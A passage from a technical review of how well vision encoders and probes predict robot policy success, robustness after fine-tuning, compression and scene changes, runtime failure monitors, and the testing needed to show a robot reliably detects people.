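They then averaged the features inside a box around each object and trained a single linear layer to predict facts about the object from that average. For scene-wide facts, they trained a linear layer on one vector summarising the whole image. The simulator supplied the boxes, so the probe, unlike a robot, did not have to find the objects.

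For each fact, the researchers rescaled the results so that the worst of the nine encoders scored 0 and the best scored 1:

*rescaled score = (encoder's result − worst result) / (best result − worst result)*

An encoder's overall score is its average score across all the facts. With a small encoder, the probe took about four minutes on one GPU, while training and testing a policy took about 30 hours.

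The policies used frozen encoders and learned from 50 demonstrations per task. Dong and colleagues ran each policy 100 times per task in three simulators: MetaWorld (50 simple tabletop tasks), RoboCasa (24 kitchen tasks) and SimplerEnv, which imitates real lab setups with a Google robot (six tasks) and a WidowX arm (four tasks).

### Correlation and rank violation

Let *Rᵢ* be the success rate of the policy that uses encoder *i*, *Sᵢ* that encoder's probe score, and *R̄* and *S̄* the averages. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two follow a straight line, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1:

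*r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]*

The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how much success a developer could lose by trusting the probe's ranking. If the probe puts two encoders in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their success rates, and otherwise it is 0. MMRV takes each encoder's largest violation and averages these, so lower is better:

*MMRV = average over i of the largest |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| among wrongly ordered pairs*

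Suppose there are three encoders:

| Encoder | Success rate | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.3 |

The probe wrongly ranks B above A, a violation of 0.10, and places C correctly. MMRV averages each encoder's largest violation, so it is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3, or about 0.067. If the probe had instead ranked A first but swapped B and C, a violation of 0.30, MMRV would be (0 + 0.30 + 0.30)/3 = 0.20. In the original example, *r* is 0.92 even though the probe ranks the wrong encoder first.

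### How well did the probe predict success?

The next best predictor on average was a few-shot test, which trains a policy on five demonstrations per task and runs it five times.

| Environment | *r*, state probe | *r*, few-shot | MMRV, state probe | MMRV, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld | 0.691 | 0.650 | 0.037 | 0.069 |
| RoboCasa | 0.760 | 0.243 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | 0.871 | 0.624 | 0.023 | 0.060 |
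| SimplerEnv, WidowX | 0.688 | −0.128 | 0.069 | 0.113 |
| Average | 0.753 | 0.347 | 0.035 | 0.068 |

Accuracy on ImageNet, depth estimation and outlining objects all had average correlations close to zero. Burns and colleagues had proposed the last of these as a predictor of robustness. When Dong and colleagues ran the few-shot policies on the full set of rollouts, the correlation in MetaWorld rose to 0.885, higher than the state probe's, but that test took about ten hours.

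RoboCasa's MMRV of 0.010 is less impressive than it looks, because the policies' success rates, averaged over the 24 tasks, ranged only from about 27 to 32 per cent. Even a bad ranking would have produced a low MMRV. No policy succeeded more than 8 per cent of the time on any of the eight pick-and-place tasks.

The best single predictor of success also varied. It was object size in MetaWorld and RoboCasa, gripper pose with the Google robot, and object orientation with the WidowX. This explains the probe's clearest error. MAE got a high overall score in the WidowX scenes because it did well on position and size, but it did poorly on the facts that mattered there. Its policy had the lowest success rate of the nine, under 4 per cent.

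A further experiment suggests that representing the scene's state helps cause success. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned five encoders in MetaWorld, both with and without training them to predict the state. Adding state prediction raised success rates by 3 to 7 percentage points.

They also set up two of the WidowX tasks, putting a carrot on a plate and stacking cubes, for a real xArm6 arm, and trained policies with five of the encoders. The probe scores from simulation correlated with real success at 0.711. When they replaced the simulator's answers with estimates from real cameras and the robot's own sensors, the correlation was 0.532. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak. With only five encoders, a correlation at least as strong as 0.711, positive or negative, would appear by chance nearly one time in five.

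### Fifteen encoders, five with policies

Liu and colleagues compared fifteen public encoders in *ALPS* (October 2026) and also trained LIBERO policies on five of them. Each position error below is the average of the errors for the current position and for predictions one and three seconds ahead.

| Encoder | Position error | Policy success |
|---|---|---|
| C-RADIOv3 | 1.33 cm | 78.2% |
| DINOv3 | 1.34 cm | 79.0% |
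| DINOv2 | 1.44 cm | 78.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 1.82 cm | 81.4% |
| CLIP | 1.88 cm | 75.0% |

SigLIP 2 had the second-worst position error, but its policy performed best. Its training on paired images and text doesn't explain this, because all five policies received their instructions through the same separate text model. Across the five encoders, the correlation between accuracy and success works out at only 0.16. MMRV is still 0.024, better than Dong and colleagues' average, because the success rates are close together. A developer who sees a low MMRV should therefore check how much the success rates differed.

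The comparison doesn't conclusively refute the probe. The policies covered four sets of tasks, but the probe covered only two, on which SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 were almost level. The success rates are also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 55 to 87 per cent for SigLIP 2 on the set with the longest tasks.

Liu and colleagues' own encoder, also called ALPS, fits the expected pattern better. A second stage of training cut its position error by 17 per cent, and policy success rose from 81.1 to 83.4 per cent. The same training cut SigLIP 2's position error by 23 per cent but made the model worse at matching pictures with captions, so improving one test score may damage something else a robot needs.

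### A larger test with mixed results

In *HIVE-Bench* (November 2026), Liang, Liang and colleagues compared 20 encoders on 24 simulated two-armed tasks, with cameras mounted on the robot. Twelve tasks used a humanoid in RoboCasa kitchens, and twelve used two arms in the RoboTwin simulator. They trained small networks to read three things from the features: the robot's joint state, an object's position, and the movement command that connects two frames. They then related read-out accuracy to policy success using Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of raw values. In the table, a positive number means that encoders with more accurate read-outs tended to have more successful policies.

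| Read-out | RoboCasa | RoboTwin | RoboTwin, including vision-language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement command | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Robot's joint state | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Object position | Not tested | 0.54 | 0.05 |

The link with object position almost disappeared when the researchers included three vision-language models, which had the three highest success rates on RoboTwin. This result covers object positions in only four tasks, and the probe had to find the object without a box, so it doesn't directly contradict Dong and colleagues.

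Even the movement read-out was useful only in some settings. On RoboTwin, the five encoders with the lowest error included one whose success rate was within half a percentage point of the best. On RoboCasa, a shortlist chosen this way did worse than one chosen at random. Liang and colleagues conclude that no measurement they tried is stable enough to replace running the robot.

### When a better score came with a worse policy

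DINOv3 beats DINOv2 at outlining objects and matching points between views. But in Liang and colleagues' RoboTwin tests with frozen encoders, the DINOv3 policy succeeded 30 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the DINOv2 policy. DINOv2 also did better on a real two-armed robot, succeeding 50 per cent of the time compared with 41 per cent for DINOv3, over 300 trials each.

*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* gives a similar example with a probe for the robot's actions. A network pretrained on ImageNet had a higher R² than the same network started from random weights (0.73 against 0.54), but a lower success rate on LIBERO (74.5 against 82.1 per cent). Most of the loss came from tasks that share a scene and differ only in the instruction. The policy's features identified the right task every time, but the policy completed only 37 per cent of these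 attempts. The probe still had some use, since the best of the four encoders tested led on both measures. In *La-JEPA* (2026), training a policy to predict the future as well as act raised its success but lowered its score on an action read-out.

*VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned a range of vision-language models into robot policies and found that the models' general ability was also a poor predictor of how well they controlled a robot. Fine-tuning the models on skills such as pointing at objects and estimating depth didn't reliably improve control.

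The sharpest drop appears in *Why Didn't a Better Encoder Produce a Better Robot Policy?*, an informal progress report by the robotics team Menlo. Menlo redesigned its encoder until probes could recover information from its compact output as well as from raw image patches. On Menlo's cleanest benchmark, the ordinary vision baseline succeeded about 90 per cent of the time and a simpler version of the new encoder about 85 per cent. A more elaborate version, which used the robot's state to decide what to extract from the image, succeeded about 54 per cent of the time. When the compact output replaced the normal visual input, the robot never succeeded. The report doesn't give the number of trials behind these figures.

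### Why the two can diverge

Menlo's explanation is that frozen pretrained encoders add little when a policy already has plenty of demonstrations. Another explanation, from a reply to the post, is that the new features had different statistics and the team may not have retuned the policy for them. The reply proposes training a linear probe to predict the expert's action from the frozen features. If this probe does much worse than one trained on raw patches, the encoder has lost information the robot needs. If it does equally well, the problem is how the policy receives the features.

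A probe and a policy may also receive different inputs. Dong and colleagues' probe receives averages, while many policies receive every patch. When Liang and colleagues gave a policy only the average of DINOv2's patches, its success rate on RoboCasa fell from 32 to 10 per cent. A probe's average error can also hide the errors that matter. A grasp depends on one object at one moment, but most objects in Liu and colleagues' scenes stay still, so the average mainly reflects things the robot never touches.

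Training an encoder on robot data can specialise it for a particular task. In *Feature Extractor or Decision Maker*, Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained an encoder and policy together to reach for a ball, then froze the encoder and trained a new policy to pick the ball up and put it in a bucket. On a real arm, the new policy failed every time, while the same type of policy always succeeded with an encoder trained for the second task. Both tasks had the same visual content, so the first encoder had apparently kept the information needed for reaching and lost what was needed for picking up. This kind of specialisation would not raise an encoder's score on a general test of scene knowledge. Consistent with this, when Liang and colleagues fine-tuned five encoders on RoboTwin, all five policies improved, but object positions became harder to read from four of the encoders.

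Finally, a better reading of objects' positions is little help to a policy that relies on finding them in familiar places.

### From success to safety

A success rate counts finished tasks. A rollout is a success if the arm knocks someone's hand aside and then puts the bowl on the plate, but a failure if the arm waits for the hand to leave until time runs out. An encoder that helps a robot notice people could therefore lower the success rate, which these studies use to measure performance.

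Rare events barely affect the average success rate. If a hand enters the workspace in one rollout in a thousand, missing it every time would change the rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, far too little to affect a ranking of encoders. Averages can also hide common failures. Liu and colleagues' best policy with the shared text model succeeded 83.4 per cent of the time overall but only 44 per cent when it had to put two coffee pots on a stove.

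Dong and colleagues' list of facts doesn't cover hazards. It includes each object's position but not the distance between a blade and a hand, and it has no entry for a person. Adding a hazard to the list would not be enough, because the overall score lets strengths make up for weaknesses. If "hand near the gripper" joined the seven existing kinds of fact with equal weight, an encoder worst at detecting hands and best at everything else would still score 7/8, or 0.875. The rescaling would also give the best encoder a 1 for hands even if it missed half of them. For safety, a developer needs an absolute minimum score for each hazard.

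### A study that would test the link

A direct test would compare hazard probe results with collisions. Researchers could start with about as many encoders as Liang and colleagues used, from several families, and train more than one policy on each, with the encoder frozen and with it fine-tuned. Before any rollouts, they would use matched scenes with and without a hand to measure how often a probe misses the hand at set distances, at set angles and when set amounts of it are hidden.

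The policies would need demonstrations of stopping or moving away from a hand. Without them, every robot might hit the hand, leaving no differences between robots for a probe score to predict. Most of the policies in the RoboShackles tests failed on every hazardous clip. The researchers would then put a dummy hand in the robot's path at different moments, in simulation and on a real arm, and use an empty glove or a sponge instead in some trials. They would record contacts, contact force, the smallest distance to the hand and needless stops, and report the worst conditions separately from the average.

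The analysis should test whether the hand probe predicts collisions better than the ordinary success rate or a general state score does, using encoder families and rooms that were not used to design the probe. If it does, developers could use the probe to reject unsuitable encoders before building a robot around them. If collisions vary widely among robots whose encoders all score well, the cause lies mainly in how the policies use the features, and developers should focus on testing the whole robot.

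## Do the representations survive fine-tuning and new surroundings?

A probe result applies to one set of weights, run by one piece of software on images from one camera. A developer may change all three between downloading an encoder and deploying the robot. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and so does compression, which stores them less precisely so that the model fits on the robot's onboard computer. Mounting the camera on a different bracket changes the images, and a software update can change how the robot processes them.

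### What fine-tuning does to the features

Freezing the encoder would preserve its features, but it can greatly reduce a VLA's success rate. When Zhang and colleagues froze the encoders and word embeddings of three vision-language models before training them as policies, success in SimplerEnv fell by 21 to 42 percentage points. In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenVLA on 1,400 simulated demonstrations. With a frozen encoder, it succeeded at most 5 per cent of the time in each of 13 test conditions, compared with 23 to 81 per cent when they trained the encoder too.

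After that training, a linear probe on OpenVLA's visual features could tell 100 kinds of object apart with 77.5 per cent accuracy, down from 79.9 per cent. Kachaev and colleagues found larger losses when they compared OpenVLA with Prismatic, the vision-language model it came from. In their tests, OpenVLA had to put a carrot on the board that showed a named sign or colour, while Prismatic only had to say where the board was.

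| Board to find | Prismatic | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 69% | 69% |
| Shape | 59% | 40% |
| Traffic sign | 48% | 29% |
| Weather symbol | 62% | 32% |
| Public information sign | 62% | 24% |

The two tests differ, but the equal scores for colour suggest that the carrot wasn't the main difficulty. Kachaev and colleagues think the model kept its knowledge of colours because they appear in robot data, and lost knowledge that it didn't need for that data.

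In *From Recovery to Drop-off*, Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou (2026) compared how well depth can be read from the vision-language model Molmo2-ER and from MolmoAct2-LIBERO, a VLA built from it. At each of the language model's 36 layers, they trained a network to estimate the distance to every pixel, and counted an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of 1.25 of a specialised depth model's. The VLA did worse at every layer. At the first layer, 64 per cent of its estimates were correct, against 71 per cent for the original model, and at the last layer, 51 per cent were correct, against 75 per cent. Switching off part of the VLA's last three layers raised its score to 58 per cent, so those layers were making depth harder to read. The experiment covers one pair of models and doesn't show whether the loss affected the robot's movements.

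Most of the damage seems to occur after the encoder. Kachaev and colleagues reduced it by training OpenVLA's internal features to stay close to those of a frozen encoder, C-RADIOv3, and this worked better when applied to the middle layers of the language model than to OpenVLA's own encoder. Grant and colleagues compared two fine-tuned versions of OpenVLA and found that they differed mainly in the last third of the language model. But robot training can damage the encoder too. *VLA-GSE* (2026) cites earlier work in which OpenVLA's DINOv2 encoder failed to estimate depth after such training.

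Some reported losses are probably less serious than they look. *VLA-GSE* also cites a case in which Qwen3-VL's score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87 to 0.04 per cent after training on robot data alone. Random guessing would score far higher, so the model had probably stopped answering questions properly, whatever its features contained. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that a little retraining often restored skills that seemed lost. This helps developers, but a robot already in use doesn't get that retraining.

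### New lighting, textures and clutter

A policy can fail in a different room even if its encoder hasn't changed. Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, tested 15 encoders on ten simulated tasks while changing the lighting or surface textures, or adding distracting objects. Encoders designed for robots did not necessarily perform better under these changes than those trained on standard image collections. Among vision transformers, the best predictor of success in the changed scenes was how well the network's attention outlined objects, which it had not been trained to do. It was a better predictor than success in the original scenes. Dong and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between outlining objects and success, but they measured ordinary success rather than how well it holds up when the scene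 changes.

Newer work suggests that much depends on how the policy pools the encoder's features. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short*, argue that policies latch onto prominent but irrelevant parts of the picture, such as the background. In *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (2025), they left the encoder frozen and added a small trainable layer that gives each patch *i*, with features *zᵢ*, a weight *aᵢ*:

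*aᵢ = exp(q · Kzᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · Kzⱼ / √d)*

*pooled features = Σᵢ aᵢVzᵢ*

The length-*d* vector *q* and the tables *K* and *V* are learned from the demonstrations. Patches that match *q* dominate the result.

Across 14 encoders in simulation, this layer raised average success in familiar scenes only from 63.1 to 66.4 per cent, but in some cases it tripled success under new lighting or table textures. It didn't help CLIP. A real arm using DINOv3 was trained to put a small box in a can, from demonstrations that contained no other objects. When the researchers added up to seven everyday items, the score without the layer fell from 87.5 to 17.5 per cent, and even one item was enough to make the policy fail. With the layer, the score fell only from 85 to 75 per cent. Each condition was tested with 20 attempts.

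This remedy is risky near people, because the layer learns to ignore whatever didn't help in the demonstrations. If no demonstration included a hand, the layer might filter out a hand just as it does a stray mug. A developer who uses such a layer should therefore probe its output as well as the encoder's.

### LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus

Many policies succeed more than 90 per cent of the time on LIBERO, where the test scenes closely resemble the training scenes. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) swaps or moves the objects, rewords the instructions or changes the task, and concludes that the high scores on the original benchmark largely reflect memorisation. This fits the collapse in π0.5's success rate when objects were moved.

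LIBERO-Plus keeps the tasks but creates 10,030 variants by changing the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instructions, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout of objects. The results below for OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT come from *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), and those for ABot-M0, a newer policy, come from *RoboSeed* (2026).

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | ABot-M0 |
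|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 1% | 56% | 66% |
| Robot's starting position | 4% | 32% | 61% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23% | 80% | 84% |
| Lighting | 8% | 89% | 95% |
| Background | 35% | 93% | 94% |
| All seven kinds of change | 16% | 70% | 80% |

ABot-M0 succeeded 97 per cent of the time on the original LIBERO. Like OpenVLA-OFT, it performed well with new lighting and backgrounds but much less well with a moved camera. When the camera moved, the success rate of a policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fell by 78.8 percentage points to 9.8 per cent. One likely reason is that a policy learns which arm movement goes with which place in the picture, and moving the camera breaks that link even if the encoder still recognises every object.

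### Updates that pass the usual test

Rerunning the tasks a robot already does, as developers often do to check an update, can miss forgetting that shows up when the scenes change. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) taught π0 LIBERO tasks one after another, mixing in stored frames from earlier tasks to prevent forgetting. π0 hardly forgot anything on the original scenes. On LIBERO-Plus versions of the same tasks, its success fell by an average of 40 to 48 points on three of the four sets of tasks and 16 on the other, often reaching almost zero after one or two new tasks.

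The vision encoder's features changed little, while those in later parts of the model changed more. Ruiz and colleagues trained linear probes on these later features to locate the object the robot was handling. On the changed scenes, probes trained on the original scenes typically did worse than guessing the object's average position. New probes trained on the changed scenes recovered part of the accuracy, so the features still contained some information about the object's position, but in a different form. After an update, a developer should try both the old probe and a new one. If only the new one works, anything that relied on the old form, including a hazard alarm, needs retraining.

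Fine-tuning to fix one weakness can also create others. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Retain*, fine-tuned the visual parts of five VLAs to cope with either new camera views or noisy images. In eight of the ten cases, average success under the other six kinds of change fell. X-VLA's success with new camera views rose from 19.6 to 89.0 per cent, but its average under the other changes fell by 4.6 points. Success with reworded instructions fell in nine of the ten cases, even though the fine-tuning changed only the visual parts. With a technique for preserving the original features, X-VLA's average under the other changes rose by 1.2 points instead, but OpenVLA-OFT's fell by 23.1.

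Compression can do similar hidden damage. *LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) compared compressed and uncompressed VLAs on identical tasks. The table shows the percentage-point change in success rate from storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16.

| Model and compression method | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simple rounding | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| π0.5, ActQuant | −0.4 | −2.3 |
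| GR00T N1.5, QuantVLA | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| UniVLA, AWQ | −0.7 | −4.3 |

Simple rounding did as well as or better than the methods designed for VLAs. The comparison measured success rates, so it doesn't show which features degraded. *QVLA* (2026) found that the vision encoder tolerated compression better than the projector and the part that generates actions, so probing only the encoder could miss damage to those other parts.

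Compression cut memory use, but the 4-bit models took up to 1.9 times as long to produce each prediction on the Jetson AGX Thor, a computer made for robots. In another test, one compressed model crashed because a number exceeded the largest value its format could hold.

Changing the inference engine (the software that runs the network) can affect performance even when the weights stay the same. The same uncompressed π0.5 file scored 3.7 points lower on LIBERO-Plus with one engine than with another, although it did equally well with both on LIBERO. Bukhari and colleagues traced part of the gap to the engine's reuse of one set of random numbers, and suspect that differences in image processing explain the rest.

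### Dirt, glare, darkness and misleading patterns

Grease on a lens blurs or hides part of every image. Glare from a steel worktop can turn a patch pure white, and dim light makes images noisier and blurs moving hands. When the hand is completely hidden in a frame, no encoder can recover it from that frame. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of OpenVLA's simulated camera image with a black rectangle, and the model's success rate fell from 57 to 17 per cent.

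A robot with a poor view may still move as if nothing were wrong. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes tests of OpenVLA, fine-tuned for a real UR5 arm, with noise added to the images. Even when the noise made the green target cloth very hard to distinguish, the predicted path stayed fairly close to the correct one. Shifting the brightness as well disturbed the path more. Operators therefore can't count on odd movements to reveal a dirty lens. A separate check for blocked, overexposed or dark images is simpler and doesn't depend on the policy.

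People can also design patterns that mislead a network, for example by drawing its attention away from the object that matters. A printed pattern may look harmless to a person and leave the hand visible, yet change the features enough to affect the robot. Random dirt is a poor test for such attacks because an attacker searches for the most harmful pattern. Xu and colleagues note that some defences fine-tune only the vision encoder. These defences need the same checks for side effects as any other fine-tuning.

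### Monitors that run after deployment

Developers cannot test every scene in advance, so some robots also run a monitor. The monitor computes a score from each new frame or prediction and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The robot can then slow down, stop or ask for help.

One common score is the Mahalanobis distance between the current features *z* and those from familiar scenes, which have mean *μ* and covariance *Σ* (a table of how the features vary together):

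*distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)*

With a single feature, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 gives a distance of 3. With 1,152 features, *Σ* has 664,128 distinct entries, so estimating it from too few frames gives unstable results. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), this distance detected unfamiliar cases with 100 per cent accuracy, but it tended to overfit the runs used to set it up and could flag successes that merely looked different.

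The choice of features also affects what a monitor can detect. The monitor in *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), built for a humanoid shop robot, measures distance in the features of the robot's joint state, so it can detect an unusual posture but not a child who has walked into view.

Other monitors score uncertainty. *FailureSpot* (2026) describes a score for policies that predict many steps ahead, based on how much successive plans disagree where they overlap. But when Mahato and Ren measured how much OpenVLA's actions varied under slight changes to the image, that variation was no better than chance at identifying the moments before a failure.

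Conformal prediction is a way to set the threshold. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), the researchers recorded 19 successful runs, took the highest score from each, and used the largest of these as the threshold. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 20. The chance that it ranks first and causes a false alarm is therefore 1 in 20, or 5 per cent. More generally, for *N* runs and a tolerated false alarm rate *α*, the threshold is the *k*th smallest of the highest scores, where

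*k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up*

This guarantee holds for any distribution of scores, but the 5 per cent is an average over the sets of 19 runs the developer might have recorded. The chance that a particular set gives a long-run false alarm rate above 10 per cent is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14 per cent. The guarantee also doesn't cover missed failures, so a monitor that produced random scores would meet it and still miss about 95 per cent of them.

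The calculation assumes that the new run is interchangeable with the recorded ones. Each frame in a run closely resembles the one before, so thousands of frames from a few runs provide much less information than the same number of independent frames. Setting the threshold frame by frame also causes too many false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 5 per cent per frame, a run of 300 frames would contain 15 on average. Using one score per run avoids this, but 19 runs from the same kitchen on the same afternoon may still be too alike. The guarantee no longer applies if the robot then moves to another kitchen or the sun reaches the worktop.

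Mahato and Ren trained a linear probe on OpenVLA's activations to recognise the steps just before a failure, using runs with the black rectangle. Given one step from just before a failure and one from well before it, the probe ranked them correctly 97 per cent of the time. This fell to 69 per cent when the image was shaken instead of covered. Both figures are probably optimistic, because the test reused the tasks, starting positions and random seed from training. With the warning threshold set at the 95th percentile of scores on unaltered images, the probe still issued 3.32 warnings per run on those same images. Some of these warnings may have been justified, because OpenVLA failed many of those runs.

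False alarms can be frequent on real robots too. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares several monitors with conformal thresholds. One of them, RND-OE, wrongly flagged 60.2 per cent of successful real-world runs. People are likely to switch off a monitor that interrupts most successful runs.

### When to repeat the tests

A developer should keep the original test images and the matched scenes with a dummy hand, so that the same tests can be run before and after a change. New surroundings also need new images, and any monitor needs a new threshold. The following changes should trigger a repeat:

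- further training of any part of the model, including training for a new task, a fix for one kind of scene or a defence against misleading patterns
- compression, or a different inference engine or processor, with a new measurement of reaction time
- a camera that someone has moved, replaced or refocused, or a change in image size, cropping or colour processing
- a different arm, gripper or starting position
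- a move to another room, or new lighting, worktops or furniture in the same one
- new tools or objects, especially sharp, shiny or transparent ones
- people who look or behave differently from those in the tests, such as children or workers in gloves
- a change in how users, or software acting for them, word the instructions
- a near miss, an unexplained stop or a lasting change in how often the monitor raises an alarm

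## How much testing shows that a hazard is reliably detected?

Repeating a test after every change is useful only if the developer has decided what counts as passing. For a person in a robot's way, the developer needs to decide how far away the robot must detect the person and how often it may fail to. The required distance depends on speeds, delays and brakes. The allowed miss rate depends on how much risk is acceptable, and a low rate takes a lot of testing to demonstrate.

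### How far away must the robot detect someone?

Suppose a person walks at speed *h* towards a robot that is driving towards them at speed *r*. The robot takes a time *t* to detect the person and start braking, then slows at a constant rate *a*. During the delay the gap shrinks by (*h* + *r*)*t*. Braking takes *r/a* seconds, in which the person covers *hr/a* and the robot *r*²/2*a*. In total,

*gap closed = (h + r)t + hr/a + r²/2a*

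With a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a robot speed of 1.0 metre per second, a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the robot must detect the person at least 0.78 + 0.80 + 0.25 = 1.83 metres away to stop before they meet.

| Situation | Delay | Braking | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walking towards a robot at 1.0 m/s | 0.3 s | 2 m/s² | 1.83 m |
| Child running at 3 m/s towards the same robot | 0.3 s | 2 m/s² | 2.95 m |
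| Walking adult, with π0.7's worst-case delay | 0.74 s | 2 m/s² | 2.97 m |
| Hand reaching at 2 m/s towards a gripper moving at 0.25 m/s | 0.3 s | 2 m/s² | 0.94 m |
| Car at 50 km/h, pedestrian crossing ahead | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 23 m |

The car's 23 metres is slightly less than the 30 metres at which probes on small driving models began to miss pedestrians. For the gripper, a wrist camera that first shows a hand when it is a few centimetres away gives far too little warning. At that range, only low speed and limited force can protect the hand.

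The international standard ISO 13855 covers the same calculation for light curtains and other protective devices. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula in the 2024 edition:

*S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z*

*K* is the speed of the approaching body or arm, *T* the time the machine takes to stop, *D_DS* how far someone can reach past the device before it responds, and *Z* an extra margin. BSI, the British standards body, says the new edition also covers mobile machines that people may approach from an unknown direction. The 2010 edition did not consider running, jumping or falling, according to CSA Group's *ISO 13855:2010*, so a robot in a home with children needs a *K* higher than walking speed.

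Camera systems also need a margin for errors in position. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, measured delays and errors for four kinds of neural network that located a person near an industrial arm. The longest delays, from the person's appearance until the arm had slowed to a safe speed, ranged from 305 to 812 milliseconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.49 to 1.30 metres in that time. Errors in depth added 0.15 to 0.40 metres. The slowest network was also the most accurate in depth, so a developer can't choose on accuracy alone. Faster processors should shorten these delays, but in some poses one of the networks didn't detect the person at all, which no margin can make up for.

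### What a run of clean trials proves

If a robot misses a share *p* of the people it should detect, the chance of *n* independent trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest miss rate that a clean run leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

For 50 clean trials, *p* is 5.8 per cent, so a robot that stops successfully in all 50 could still hit one person in 17. For *n* clean trials, *p* is roughly 3/*n*.

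Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean trials needed for a given claim:

*n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)*

A claim of under 1 miss in 100 needs 299 trials, under 1 in 1,000 needs 2,995, and under 1 in 10,000 needs 29,956.

Even a good robot can fail such a test. If its true miss rate is 1 in 3,000, three times better than a claim of 1 in 1,000, it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a miss. For a 90 per cent chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 28,000. A developer can plan a longer test that allows some misses. The same claim can be supported by about 4,740 trials with one miss, or about 6,290 with two. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) gives a larger example, in which a stop-sign detector must miss fewer than 149 signs on 100,000 images to show a miss rate of at most 0.002 with 99.99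 per cent confidence.

The developer has to set the number of trials and permitted misses before testing. A developer who adds trials after each miss until the result looks acceptable will pass an unsafe robot more than 5 per cent of the time.

### One approach is one trial

A camera running at 30 frames a second records 3,000 images in 100 seconds, but successive frames are too alike to count as 3,000 separate trials.

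*The missing link* (2021), a safety analysis for automated driving, counts a person as missed if the detector fails in at least 14 of up to 55 frames as the car approaches, and assumes that each failure is independent. With a miss rate of 10 per cent per frame, the chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames is then about 0.08 per cent. But if the same 10 per cent miss rate per frame comes from people the detector misses in every frame, the chance of missing a person is 10 per cent, more than a hundred times higher.

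Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, used lidar data to test whether a car detector would keep its false detections below set limits after a change in distance, weather or dataset. They got a clear answer in 168 of 240 comparisons when they counted each frame as a trial, but in only 5 when they counted each continuous recording in the same data as one trial. One of their two datasets, nuScenes, has 150 recordings in its validation set, about half the 299 needed just to choose a detection threshold for a 1 per cent limit.

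A robot developer should therefore count each approach by a person as one trial, and count it as a miss if the robot doesn't brake in time. This count also works for a policy that never reports what it detects. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) uses a similarly strict definition for navigation. It limits the chance that the robot misses an obstacle even once during a run, and treats each environment as one sample.

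Developers should also record the longest gap in detection. In simulations of one car following another, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that detecting the car ahead in more than about 75 per cent of frames did not reduce collisions further, and that the length of the gaps mattered much more.

Three hundred separate approaches by the same ten volunteers in one kitchen are only weak evidence that the robot will detect an eleventh person, or people in another kitchen. If the robot can't detect one person in 20 because of something they wear, there is a 60 per cent chance that a group of ten volunteers includes nobody the robot would miss for that reason.

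### Who, in what clothes and in what light?

An overall miss rate is an average weighted by how often each situation occurs:

*overall miss rate = Σᵢ (share of encounters in situation i × miss rate in situation i)*

An overall detection rate can hide failures in rare situations. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, found an example in an object detector trained on street scenes. It detected 65 per cent of 24,650 people overall, and 65 per cent in clear daylight. It detected 58 per cent on rainy nights, and 5 out of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. With so few cases, the true rate in fog could be from about 8 to 45 per cent, but even the top of that range is well below the overall rate.

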